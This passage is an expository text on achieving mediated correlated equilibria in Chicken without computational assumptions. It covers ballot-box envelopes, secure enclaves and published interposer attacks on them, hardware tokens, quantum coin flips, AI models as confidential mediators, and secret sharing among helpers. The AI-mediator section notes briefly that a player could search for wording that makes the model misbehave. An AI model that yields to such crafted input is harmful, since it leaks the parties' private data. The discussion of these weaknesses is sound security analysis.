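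Their 2008 construction gets rid of it by changing how the inverse works. After the shuffle, the operator privately reads the top row, reseals it, and puts each envelope back in a super-envelope with its partner. The operator then rearranges the five super-envelopes out of sight, so that the top row is in order, and opens that row in public. In the example, the operator alone sees 21453, while the players see 12345 every time, which also proves that the operator rearranged the envelopes correctly. The operator learns only a random order unrelated to the secret. Izmalkov and colleagues call such an operator, whether a person or a machine, a verifiable device.

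The 13-operation procedure for Chicken meets the stricter standard because the players never open anything random in public. The difference between the two standards matters only when the players have no other way to generate a shared random bit. Two players who can speak at the same time can generate one themselves, so a public random bit from the procedure gives them nothing new.

### What happens if a player walks out

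In the 2005 procedure, the players do the calculation themselves, and each holds part of it in their own envelopes. A player who leaves takes that part away, so the others can't finish. Izmalkov and colleagues dealt with this by imposing a fine large enough that nobody would want to leave.

In 2008 they explained why a fine may not be enough. Suppose a government sells its gas fields and then its oil fields in a series of auctions, each depending on secret information from the one before. If a bidder disappears halfway through, a fine does not recover the missing information. The government may also not know how large to make the fine, because it doesn't know how much a bidder stands to lose by staying.

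*Subcontracted Rational SFE* (Lepinski and Micali, 2005), on secure function evaluation (SFE), took a step towards a solution by having the players hand all their envelopes to a referee at the start. The referee must then multiply permutations without reading them, which it does by trial and error. It produces a random permutation with the ballot box, tests whether it matches the sealed one, and tries again if not. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/120 and uses up a copy, so every bit needs 120k copies to keep the risk of failure to about e⁻ᵏ. For k = 20, each bit needs 2,400 copies, or 12,000 envelopes, and the referee runs out of copies about twice in a billion multiplications.

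The 2008 construction needs only five envelopes per bit and never fails. Once the players have given their inputs, everything needed to finish is on the table. A player who then walks out does not affect the result, and if the operator leaves at any point, somebody else can take over.

The players can still refuse to give an input. To choose a bit, each player receives two super-envelopes, the first containing a 0 and the second a 1. The player takes them out of sight, either swaps them or leaves them in order, and returns them. The first envelope then holds the player's choice, and the operator destroys the other. A player who does nothing therefore chooses 0. Without an extra gadget to hide the difference between doing nothing and choosing 0, everyone sees the refusal, and the operator continues with zeros for that player.

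None of this matters for a correlated equilibrium, because the mediator draws without any input from the players. A player who leaves only misses the mediator's advice.

### What the equipment has to do

Envelopes alone do not make a protocol safe from an unbounded player. Lepinski, Micali and colleagues (2004) had already used them in a protocol that reaches correlated equilibrium payoffs in any game without giving groups of players extra power. The protocol uses ordinary envelopes, which don't have to look identical, and messages that all players can hear, with no ballot box. It guarantees that either all honest players get their results or nobody does. But its security is only computational, so a player who can break the codes can defeat it.

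With the ballot box, the players rely on the equipment instead of a mediator. Izmalkov and colleagues argue that this requires much less trust than relying on a mediator, who must calculate correctly, work unobserved, and keep the secret for life. Lotteries and casinos already trust shuffling machines with large sums. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008) add in *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* that physical assumptions should be few, simple and reasonable, so they reject an ordinary computer as the mediator.

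If the equipment fails, the damage in Chicken is the same as when a Chooser breaks the encryption. A player 2 who can recognise a super-envelope by a crease in the paper knows player 1's advice, and if it could also decide which super-envelope to keep, it would pick its favourite pair every time. The players should therefore fix a rule in advance, such as keeping the first one that comes out. Unlike in the encryption protocol, neither role is safe, because player 1 could recognise a crease too. But unlimited computing power no longer gives a player an advantage, because cheating now depends on eyesight and sleight of hand.

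In *Basing Cryptographic Protocols on Tamper-Evident Seals*, Moran and Naor study containers that are easier to make. A player can open one without permission, but the original sender can tell afterwards, as with a scratch card. In Chicken, such a seal might be enough if both players inspect the envelopes before they move. A player who finds that the other has peeked can dare, and the other gets at most 1.

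Another objection comes from Kol and Naor (2008), who in *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information* call the hardware requirements "very strict" and doubt whether players who are far apart could satisfy them. Izmalkov and colleagues accept that the players have to be in the same place, and note that this is true of any procedure with envelopes, because the players must be able to see that nobody secretly opens one.

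## What could serve as an envelope when the players are machines?

Players at a table can watch each other seal envelopes and keep them in plain view, so nobody can copy or open one in private. Two programs running in different data centres cannot do this. They can exchange encrypted messages, but the recipient can copy a message and spend any amount of time trying to decrypt it in private.

The ballot-box construction of Izmalkov and colleagues requires identical-looking envelopes that hide and protect their contents, a shuffle that nobody can predict or steer, and both players watching every step. None of these conditions depends on a hard mathematical problem. Some of the substitutes that engineers and cryptographers have proposed for machines also avoid relying on one, while others reintroduce it elsewhere.

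### A program sealed inside a processor

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts whatever it keeps in main memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes the promise to users as private data and correct computation, even on a server they don't control. Intel sells this technology as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP.

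The good mediator in Chicken is a program of a few lines. If the players load it into an enclave, each needs to know that the enclave is running this program and not another. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave can produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program.
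2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key, together with a public key that belongs to the program.
3. The distant player checks the signature against a public key certified by the chip's maker, and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.
4. The player uses the program's public key to set up an encrypted channel to it.

Step 3 again relies on a computationally hard problem. The key for checking signatures is public, so an unbounded player can try every secret key until one matches. It can then sign a false attestation without touching any hardware. If an unbounded player 2 owns the machine, player 2 can run a program that always tells player 1 to chicken out, and can then dare. Player 2 gets 5 and player 1 gets 1, as with an unbounded Chooser. Even if the program is genuine, player 2 can decrypt the advice on its way to player 1.

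The players can avoid this by putting the machine with the bounded player, much as they can make the bounded player the Chooser. Suppose player 1 is bounded and owns the machine. Player 1 reads its own advice directly from the machine and forwards player 2's advice in encrypted form. The unbounded player 2 never receives anything that contains player 1's advice, and player 1 cannot compute the keys. But player 1 now has the machine to itself, and three attacks published in 2025 show that the owner of such a machine needs little computing power to attack it.

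### Reading an enclave with a cheap circuit board

All three attacks use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap only reads the traffic between them. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* attributes the attack's success to deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into data when the data has few possible values.

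A mediator's advice is data of this kind. In Chicken the mediator draws from only three pairs of recommended moves, so a program that always stored its draw at the same address would produce only three ciphertexts. After a few games, player 1 could match each ciphertext with what both players did, and in later games it would know player 2's advice from the ciphertext.

The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the secret key with which SGX signs its attestations. Whoever holds that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware. SecurityWeek reports that the device needs physical access to the server and costs less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics. Extracting the key took at most 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. A bounded player with such a device and physical access to the server can therefore forge the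 same attestations that an unbounded player could forge by calculation.

The second attack, Battering RAM, uses a device that cost KU Leuven researchers less than 50 euros. It behaves normally while the machine starts up. Then, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, the attacker flips a switch and the device redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, where encrypted data can be corrupted or replayed. The enclave then no longer hides its contents or protects them from changes. In Chicken, player 1 could put back an old encrypted draw that it liked without decrypting it. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) also report reading and writing arbitrary protected data on Intel's newer server version of SGX, extracting a key that underlies its attestations, and forging attestation reports on fully updated AMD machines.

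WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory. The third attack, TEE.fail, extends WireTap to the newer DDR5, and its device also costs under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they extracted keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Schneier on Security reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the core of the operating system, which a player who owns the machine can easily do.

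AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. A customer who trusts the data centre's guards may accept this, but in a game the person with physical access to the machine may be the opponent. The players could rent a machine from a neutral host, whom they would have to trust to keep interposers out but not to draw the advice. An unbounded player who can tap the lines could still read the other player's advice.

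### Devices that one player makes for the other

Players can also send each other hardware tokens. A token is a small sealed device, such as a chip card, that one player programs and gives to the other. The holder can enter inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside.

One of the simplest kinds of token holds two items. The holder enters 0 or 1, and the token outputs the corresponding item and then permanently stops working. This is oblivious transfer in hardware, since the holder gets only one item and the maker never learns which. In Chicken, a single token of this kind can replace the mediator, provided the player who makes it is honest.

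1. Player 1 picks its own action at random, D with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3.
2. If it has D, it stores C twice in the token. If it has C, it stores one C and one D in a random order.
3. Player 2 enters a random bit and plays the action that comes out.

The three pairs (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) then each come up a third of the time. If player 1 has C, it can't determine which item player 2 read. If player 2 reads C, player 1 is equally likely to have C or D. Nothing is encrypted, so computing power doesn't help either player.

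Player 1 can cheat, however, by storing C twice and daring every time, which earns it 5. Player 2 cannot detect this, because it sees only one item. Goyal, Ishai and colleagues (2010) solve the problem in general in *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, proving that players with one-time tokens can carry out any joint computation securely, even if both have unlimited computing power and either of them builds its tokens to cheat. They use the tokens to build a form of oblivious transfer that withstands such cheating, then build all other computations from it by known methods. Each token needs to hold only two bits, and a factory could produce the tokens before anyone knows what the players will compute.

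Two unbounded players who add the minmax punishment can therefore reach the payoffs of every correlated equilibrium, including 10/3 each in Chicken, but only if the tokens are tamper-proof. In the simple version above, a player 2 who read both items would know player 1's action and average 11/3, as a Chooser does by breaking the encryption.

Modern work on such tokens started with Katz's 2007 paper, *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware*. Its protocol relies on digital signatures and on the same Diffie–Hellman assumption as ElGamal, so its security is not unconditional. Katz's goal was instead to keep protocols secure when many of them run at once without a trusted party to set them up. Katz requires the hardware to stop the holder from learning anything beyond the token's answers or interfering with its random numbers, and to stop the maker from sending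 it messages after handing it over. An honest player who receives a token from an opponent has no guarantee about what it computes.

In return, the players don't have to agree on a manufacturer. Each can program its own tokens or buy them from a vendor it trusts. An independent laboratory could also show that a vendor's tokens can be tampered with, whereas it seems impossible to show that a trusted party secretly kept a key it should have erased.

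A token might also send messages back to its maker. In *Universally Composable Multiparty Computation with Partially Isolated Parties*, Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs allow for a limited number of bits sent this way. In Chicken a player's advice is a single bit, so a one-bit leak could reveal it if the token knows the advice.

Players with unequal computing power may also differ in their ability to make tokens. In *David and Goliath Commitments*, Moran and Segev consider a powerful Goliath, who can make tokens, and a limited David, who cannot. Sending tokens only from Goliath to David is enough for any joint computation, but their general result still assumes that oblivious transfer is possible with ordinary messages.

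### If the holder can reset the token

A one-time token has to record that it has been used. A holder that can erase this record, for example by cutting the power at the right moment, can read both items. A stateless token is easier to build, and resetting it achieves nothing because its answer depends only on the current input. But the holder can query it without limit, and enough queries will reveal everything the token can do.

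*Interactive Locking, Zero-Knowledge PCPs, and Unconditional Cryptography*, a second paper by Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, limits how many questions a player can ask a token but not the player's computing power. This limit is reasonable for a physical token, which answers at its own speed however fast its holder can think. Under this limit, stateless tokens let one player commit to a bit securely even when both players have unlimited computing power. With 500-bit inputs, for example, the method works as follows.

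1. The sender picks a random stretch of 2⁴⁰⁰ consecutive inputs. The stretch lies in the first half of all inputs if the sender is committing to 0, and in the second half if it is committing to 1. The sender programs a token to answer 1 on this stretch and 0 everywhere else, and hands it over.
2. The receiver picks a random function that condenses a 500-bit number to 250 bits. The sender applies it to the starting point of the stretch and sends the result.
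3. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the starting point. The receiver checks it against the 250 bits and against the token.

Each question the receiver asks has only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of hitting the stretch. A receiver asking a million questions a second for a century would almost certainly miss it. The 250 bits don't help, because the function scatters starting points with the same result across the whole range.

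A dishonest sender could plant stretches in both halves and decide later which one to reveal. Each half has room for at most 2¹⁰⁰ separate stretches, so there are at most 2²⁰⁰ pairs with one stretch from each half. To cheat, the sender needs a pair whose starting points give the same 250 bits. The chance of this is about 2⁻²⁵⁰ for any one pair, so the chance that at least one pair works is below 2⁻⁵⁰. The sender cannot search for a better arrangement, because it learns the function only after giving the token away.

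The proof that no commitment can withstand both an unbounded sender and an unbounded receiver does not apply to tokens, because it assumes that each party sees everything the other sends. The receiver of a token sees only its outputs for the inputs the receiver chooses.

Commitments made with stateless tokens are enough for Blum's coin toss, so two unbounded players who take turns can use them to reach every Nash lottery, including the one that gives each player 3 in Chicken. To reach more than that, the players need oblivious transfer, and Goyal and colleagues prove that stateless tokens cannot provide it unless a player can build one token into another. Without tokens, the messages fit either only one choice by the receiver, so an unbounded sender learns the choice, or both choices, so an unbounded receiver can work out both items. Tokens hide each player's questions from the other, but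 the players can make up for this by asking the tokens extra questions while otherwise following the protocol. A protocol that gave both players 10/3 in Chicken would also give them oblivious transfer, so they must get less than that.

If tokens can contain other tokens, oblivious transfer becomes possible. The receiver commits to its choice with a token A and gives A to the sender. The sender puts A and the two items inside a new token B and gives B to the receiver. The receiver enters its choice and the information that opens the commitment. B uses A to check that the two agree, then outputs the chosen item. The sender never sees the opening, and the receiver cannot open the commitment in two ways. The players can then reach 10/3 again, although the sender must put a device made by its opponent inside its own.

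A physically unclonable function is an object, often a chip, whose answers depend on tiny random variations in its manufacture. Nobody, including the maker, can build a second one that gives the same answers. After giving a genuine one away, the maker knows only the answers it recorded beforehand, and the holder knows only the answers it has asked for. Each player then has secrets that the other cannot compute, even with unlimited computing power. However, a dishonest maker could supply a chip that calculates random-looking answers from a secret key. The maker could then predict every answer, and the holder would have one more token with unknown contents.

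### Quantum messages

Quantum physics doesn't provide envelopes against unbounded players, even though it limits what anyone can copy or read without a trace. Suppose Alice commits to heads by sending Bob one part of a quantum system and keeping the other. If the commitment hides her choice, Bob's part must look the same for heads as for tails. Quantum theory then implies that some operation on Alice's part alone changes the whole system from the heads version to the tails version, so she can wait until the reveal to choose. Dominic Mayers, and independently Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, published this result in 1997.

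Lo also proved in 1997 that oblivious transfer fails in a similar way. If the sender cannot tell which item the receiver wants, the receiver can read one item without disturbing the system, apply an operation that switches its choice, and read the other.

Weak coin flipping remains possible because it only has to keep a cheat from winning too often. If the protocol must keep a cheat from biasing the flip toward either result, even the best quantum protocol lets the cheat get the result they want with probability 1/√2, or about 71%. In Chicken, the weak version is enough to choose between (C,D) and (D,C), because the players want opposite results.

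Kerenidis and Zhang use weak coin flips to draw from longer lists. The players write down 2ᵏ pairs of actions and choose one by fixing the k binary digits of its position, one at a time. Before each digit is fixed, each player announces which value would give them the higher expected payoff. If they agree, they use that value. Otherwise, they flip a quantum coin that a cheating player can bias by at most ε/k. With all payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, a player who cheats in all k flips gains at most ε.

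The published version of their paper contains two theorems for players with unlimited computing power. The first covers lotteries over pure Nash equilibria, in which neither player randomises. For any ε and δ above zero, the players can talk and then play the game so that neither can gain more than ε by deviating, and each expects at least its payoff from the lottery minus δ. The second gives the same guarantee for every correlated equilibrium, but relies on the added stage in which a player can reject the other's move. Kerenidis and Zhang's earlier version, from 2011, contains only the second theorem.

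They need that stage because both players learn the whole pair. The following case shows how much it changes. Suppose that a mediator in Chicken draws (C,C) with probability 1/4 and each of (C,D) and (D,C) with probability 3/8, which gives each player 3.25. The players could write the list of eight pairs in this order:

(C,C), (C,C), (C,D), (D,C), (C,D), (D,C), (C,D), (D,C).

The first four pairs give each player an average of 3.5 and the last four an average of 3, so both players ask for the first half. Within that half, the first two pairs give 4 and the next two give 3, so they agree again. Without flipping a coin, they end up with (C,C) and 4 points each every time, which no mediator could achieve in Chicken itself.

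Kerenidis and Zhang write that the extra stage leaves the equilibria of the game unchanged, but here it creates a new one, in which both players always play C. The threat to reject is also empty, because a player whose opponent dares would lose 1 point by carrying it out. In the published version, they acknowledge that the protocol does not rule out such threats, and that it matches the payoffs of a correlated equilibrium but not necessarily its probabilities.

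Carl Miller proved in 2020 that the number of rounds in any quantum weak coin flip must grow exponentially in 1/√ε, so both versions are too optimistic in saying that the players' work grows only polynomially in 1/ε. The players can therefore have a nearly fair coin, but not one with a negligible bias. Quantum messages replace the public coin, and nothing in the protocol serves as an envelope.

### An AI model as the confidential third party

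*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the mediator's job to an AI model. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and strict limits on the model's inputs and outputs. For example, two research groups could each submit a list of their current projects, and the model could output only whether the groups are competing. Such a task is hard for cryptographic protocols because nobody can write it as a precise function.

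The parties have to trust that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, that information leaves only through the agreed output, and that everyone can verify that the right model is running with the right prompt. They also have to trust that the model is good enough at the task and behaves as they expect. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic proofs.

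Shumailov and colleagues tested the last requirement on a simple puzzle, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, whether proposed three-colourings of a thousand random graphs were correct. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. It did better at writing code to check them. Current models are far more capable, but Chicken doesn't require one, because a few lines of ordinary code can draw the advice. A model is useful when the mediator must weigh information that players describe in their own words. But using a model adds a weakness, because a player could search for wording that makes it misbehave. They note that this search is easier if the model is public.

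How the players verify the model determines whether they still depend on a hard problem. A version built today would run in an enclave, so it would have the same forgeable signatures and exposure to interposers. When the proposal appeared, enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips also did not keep data in memory confidential, and operators had to switch the chips off and on to clear them. Shumailov and colleagues also imagine a model built permanently into a chip. The players would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, lock it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use. This version would need no signature because the players inspect the chip themselves.

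### Which substitutes remove the hard problem?

The table assumes that both players have unlimited computing power, and shows what each can get in Chicken if both get the same amount.

| Substitute | Still needs a hard problem? | What else must hold | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with remote attestation | Yes | Nobody attaches a device to the machine | No guarantee |
| Katz's tokens | Yes | Tokens are tamper-proof | No guarantee |
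| One-time tokens | No | Tokens are tamper-proof and nobody can reset them | 10/3 |
| Stateless tokens | No | Tokens are tamper-proof and answer a limited number of questions | At least 3, less than 10/3 |
| Stateless tokens that can contain others | No | As above | 10/3 |
| Quantum coin flip | No | Each player's own quantum equipment works | 3, to within ε |
| AI model in an enclave | Yes | As for the enclave, and the model behaves as expected | No guarantee |
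| AI model in hardware that both players inspect | No | Inspection finds every hidden part, and the model behaves as expected | 10/3 |

Enclaves still rely on a computationally hard problem, but in the chip maker's signatures instead of the players' messages. The players can avoid this reliance if both can visit the machine once before it is sealed. For every future game, each player leaves two random 100-bit strings with the machine, one for C and one for D, and keeps a copy. To advise a player, the machine sends the matching string. An eavesdropper sees only random bits and has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of forging the other string. At 200 bits a game, one gigabyte lasts a player for about 40 million games. The machine then needs neither a signature nor an encrypted channel, but somebody still has to guard it for as long as the players use it.

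## Do additional players remove the need for hardness assumptions?

When two players talk, both hear everything they say to each other, so talk alone cannot replace the mediator. A third person can hear things that one of the two does not. With two helpers, players 1 and 2 can each get an expected payoff of 10/3 in Chicken just by talking, however much computing power anyone has. This requires private channels and helpers who side with neither player, but no envelopes or tamper-proof hardware.

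### Dealing cards by telephone

Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, consider how people can deal cards over the telephone so that nobody receives a card that someone else holds or learns anything about the other hands. Two players can do this only by assuming that some computational problem is hard, but three can do it without that assumption.

Suppose two players have each picked a hand and want to check that no card is in both. They agree on a secret renumbering of the deck, and each sends the renumbered hand to a third player, who announces whether the two hands overlap. The third player sees only numbers that could stand for any cards, and the other two never see each other's hands. More computing power would not help any of them, because the messages they receive do not contain the missing information.

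Bárány and Füredi assume that the players do not form coalitions and that every pair has a perfectly secret line. The later protocols without cryptography depend on similar conditions.

### Chicken with two helpers

Bárány's *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* extends the idea from cards to a mediator's advice, for four or more players. Dodis and colleagues point out that only two of the four need to make decisions in the game, while the other two help them hide information from each other. The following version for Chicken uses Bárány's safeguards and two helpers, Ann and Max, who do not play the game.

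1. Ann shuffles the list of three pairs and tells Max the order. Suppose it is (C,C), (D,C), (C,D).
2. Player 1 picks a position at random and tells player 2, but not the helpers. Suppose it picks position 1.
3. Ann and Max each send player 1 the first column of the list (C, D, C) and player 2 the second column (C, C, D).
4. Each player checks that its two copies match and plays the action at position 1.

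Player 1 finds C. It knows that it would also have found C at position 3, and that player 2 has C at one of these two positions and D at the other. It does not know which position gives player 2 C, so it considers C and D equally likely for player 2, as it would with the mediator. Player 2 is in the same situation. The helpers know the order but not the position, so they do not know the advice. As in the encryption protocol, nobody can steer the outcome as long as whoever picks the position does not know the order.

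If the helpers also play the game, they need advice too, so nobody can be allowed to know both the order and the position. The players can prevent this with a second layer of scrambling, in which one player sends the position in code and another sends a table that converts each code into only the receiver's own action.

The second copy in step 3 lets player 1 detect a lie. If Ann sends player 1 a false column, it will not match the one from Max. Player 1 then stops the conversation and reports the mismatch. Everyone checks the record of past messages, and the others hold the liar to its minmax payoff. A player who raises a false alarm receives the same punishment.

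*Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) describes two weaknesses of this scheme. The minmax punishment may not be credible, and a player who notices cheating may prefer not to report it. For example, Max might send player 1 the second column instead of the first. Player 1 would then know player 2's advice, which would raise player 1's expected payoff from 10/3 to 11/3, so player 1 would have no reason to report the cheating.

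### Three players, or five

Elchanan Ben-Porath addressed the first weakness by using a Nash equilibrium as the punishment. According to Wang's *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025), he showed in the 1990s that three or more players can approximately reach any correlated equilibrium that has rational probabilities and gives each player more than that player's worst Nash equilibrium does. Two players would need an urn and balls. Gerardi says the 1998 version of this work still relies on players being able to verify past messages publicly.

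Ben-Porath's *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information* (2003) covers games in which players also have private information. Three or more players send private messages and make public announcements. The result is a sequential equilibrium, which requires rational play at every step and specifies what each player believes after a message that nobody should have sent. The method requires a Nash equilibrium worse for every player than the outcome they want to reach. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium qualifies because it gives each player 5/2.

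The proof for three players contained an error. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) showed that no three-player protocol with a fixed maximum length can work for every such game. In the counterexample, each player holds part of a secret bit. A player gets 1 if all three name the bit correctly, 2 if it names the bit correctly but another player does not, and −3 if it names the bit incorrectly.

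If the conversation has a fixed maximum length, there is a first round by which all three players are certain to know the bit. Before that round, at least one player may still be in doubt, and another can cheat by sending that player false messages during the round. The cheater still learns the bit in the same round, so it is too late to punish the cheater by withholding information.

A conversation of random length avoids this problem, because a cheat can't be sure which round is decisive. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern had already given such a protocol in 2006, with a constant expected length. Ben-Porath published a small correction in 2021 that makes the original proof work for four or more players. According to *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, by Heller, Solan and Tomala, three players are also enough in games where all players have the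 same information at every point, which include repeated games.

Gerardi's protocol needs five players, but it doesn't need punishment or a record of past messages. Three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority. A single liar can't change what the receiver believes, so no one has a reason to lie. With only these four players, everyone would know every message, so the protocol needs a fifth to keep anything private.

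With this protocol, five players can reach every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities as a sequential equilibrium, even one that gives a player less than any Nash equilibrium would. In the 4×4 game with the costly threat, three helpers would let the players get the payoffs they would get with a mediator, instead of 9 each. The conversation must end when the protocol does, because otherwise a player who received disappointing advice could reveal it afterwards.

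Drawing a pair from a finite list can produce only rational probabilities. Gerardi handles many equilibria with irrational probabilities by using a public lottery to choose among rational equilibria, but the players then know which equilibrium was chosen, and their expectations change. Wang keeps the lottery's result secret from the players who will receive the advice, and claims that five players can then reach any correlated equilibrium. Reaching irrational probabilities exactly has little practical importance, since a long enough list can approximate them as closely as desired.

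### Splitting a secret into shares

Protocols use secret sharing to protect players against groups of cheats. Dodis and Rabin describe the classic method, due to Adi Shamir. Suppose Ann wants to share the number 7 among four people so that any two can recover it but no one can learn anything about it alone. She works modulo 11, picks a random slope, say 3, and gives person x the value of the line 7 + 3x. Max shares the number 2 in the same way, with slope 5.

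| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum of the two shares | 6 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

As with the straight line that combined three commitments, a single point is consistent with every possible secret, so person 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share, even with unlimited computing power. Persons 1 and 2 together know that the line goes from 10 to 2, which is a step of 3 modulo 11, so they can compute the secret as 10 − 3 = 7.

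The last row shows how people can calculate with numbers that none of them knows. Each person adds their own two shares, and the results lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and the group has to exchange more messages to get back to a straight line. To hide a secret from any k people, the sharer uses a polynomial of degree k. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2k and takes 2k + 1 points to determine, so this method needs more than 2k people.

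Even more people are needed if some of them may lie. Suppose person 3 reports a share of 6 for Ann's number instead of 5. The other three shares still fit one line, so everyone can see which share is false. With only three people and shares of 10, 2 and 6, each pair of shares would fit a different line, giving a secret of 7, 1 or 5, and nobody could tell who had lied.

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and separately David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, proved that a group can carry out any joint computation without hardness assumptions if fewer than a third of its members cheat. This holds even if the cheaters pool their information and have unlimited computing power. In 1989, Tal Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit to just under half. Their protocol has a tiny probability of error and needs a broadcast channel, on which everyone hears the same message and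 knows that the others have heard it too.

Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, use shares to replace the mediator in four steps.

1. Every participant picks a random number and gives each of the others a share of it.
2. Together they compute shares of the sum of these numbers, which selects a line on the list of actions, and then shares of each player's action on that line.
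3. Everyone sends player 1 their share of player 1's action, and does the same for each other player.
4. Each player combines the shares it has received and plays the resulting action.

The sum of the players' numbers is random as long as one player is honest. With four players, no single cheater can stop the others from finishing or learn more than the cheater's own action. Geffner and Halpern prove that this gives a sequential equilibrium, which lowers the number of players required from Gerardi's five to four.

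The difficult part is deciding what a player should believe after receiving a message that breaks the rules. A player who thought the whole computation had gone wrong might want to disobey its advice. Geffner and Halpern let the player assume that the sender misbehaved only towards it and that the others are still treating one another honestly. The player then expects them to finish correctly whatever it does, so it has no reason to deviate.

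### How many cheats a group can withstand

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern distinguished two kinds of deviating players in 2006. Up to k players may deviate as a coalition if it benefits them. Up to t others may do anything, because they are malicious or because nobody knows what they want. An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if the t players cannot harm the rest and no coalition of up to k players gains by deviating, even with the t players' help.

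Abraham and colleagues worked out how many players, n, are enough to replace a mediator while preserving this property. They also proved that each limit is tight, meaning that some games need that many players. The last two columns of the table show the smallest n for two simple cases.

| Number of players | Must players be bounded? | What else they need | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
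| n > 3k + 3t | No | Nothing | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | No | Known payoffs and an effective punishment | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | No | A broadcast channel | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Yes | Nothing | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Yes | Public keys that everyone trusts | 2 | 3 |

All five rows assume private lines between the players. In the last three rows, a cheat may still gain, but the players can make that gain as small as they like. With 2k + 2t players or fewer, no protocol works for every game without hardness assumptions, even with a broadcast channel. With one possible cheat and no malicious players, that limit is two players, the familiar case.

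In the second row, each malicious player raises the required number of players by more than each rational one does, because the threat of punishment deters only players who care about their payoffs. Punishing a coalition is also harder than punishing one player. Dodis and Rabin note that holding one member to its minmax payoff might greatly benefit another member, who could pose as honest and tell the first to cheat.

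The limits apply only if the equilibrium is already robust with a real mediator. The good mediator's advice in Chicken is robust only for k = 1 and t = 0. If players 1 and 2 formed a coalition, both would play C every time and each would get 4 instead of 10/3. A malicious player 2 who always dared would reduce player 1's expected payoff to 2/3, with or without a mediator. The 1988 and 1989 theorems are more useful for Chicken with many helpers because they limit what a group can learn or change, regardless of the payoffs.

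The table also applies only when messages arrive in rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) covers networks where a message can take arbitrarily long. In these networks, the other players can't tell whether a player has refused to send a message or the message is late. For coalitions of k rational players, the requirement rises from n > 3k to n > 4k, and Geffner and Halpern show that n > 4k is also enough for sequential equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 would then need three helpers instead of two.

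### Lines that nobody can read

Protocols with additional players rely on private channels instead of hardness assumptions. On the internet, people usually create private channels with public-key encryption. Dodis and Rabin note that doing so brings back a computational assumption and also requires a system of trusted public keys.

An unbounded player who can tap the lines would therefore defeat the protocol without breaking any of its rules. In the version with Ann and Max, if player 2 reads the column that Ann sends to player 1, it learns player 1's advice, because it already knows the position. It then gains as much as an unbounded Chooser that reads the Preparer's advice. If player 1 is instead the unbounded player and reads Ann's message to Max before naming a position, it can select (D,C) every time and get 5.

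The lines must therefore be private for a reason that does not depend on computation. The players could meet in person or use a cable nobody else can reach. They could also use a one-time pad, a string of random bits the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. Suppose Ann writes C as 0 and D as 1, so that the column C, D, C becomes 010. If the pad is 110, she flips the first two bits and sends 100. For every possible column, some pad would have produced the same message, so an eavesdropper learns nothing.

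A one-time pad does not stop anyone from changing the message. Player 2 could flip the second bit in transit and turn a D into a C without being able to read the message. The pairs of random 100-bit strings suggested for a sealed machine also prevent this, because nobody can guess the string for the other action. With either method, the two ends of each line must exchange random bits beforehand in a way the unbounded player cannot observe.

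Some pairs of players can do without a private line. If players 1 and 2 have none, player 1 can split the position into two numbers that add up to it modulo 3, and send one through Ann and the other through Max. Each helper sees only a random number, and player 2 adds the two to recover the position. Bárány and Füredi prove that a fair card deal is possible exactly when the network of private lines stays connected after any one player is removed.

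A sender who splits a message into two numbers can hide extra information in the choice of numbers. To prevent this, Ann and Max can agree beforehand on a secret random number, which Ann adds to her part and Max subtracts from his. Player 2 still gets the right sum but learns nothing else from the parts.

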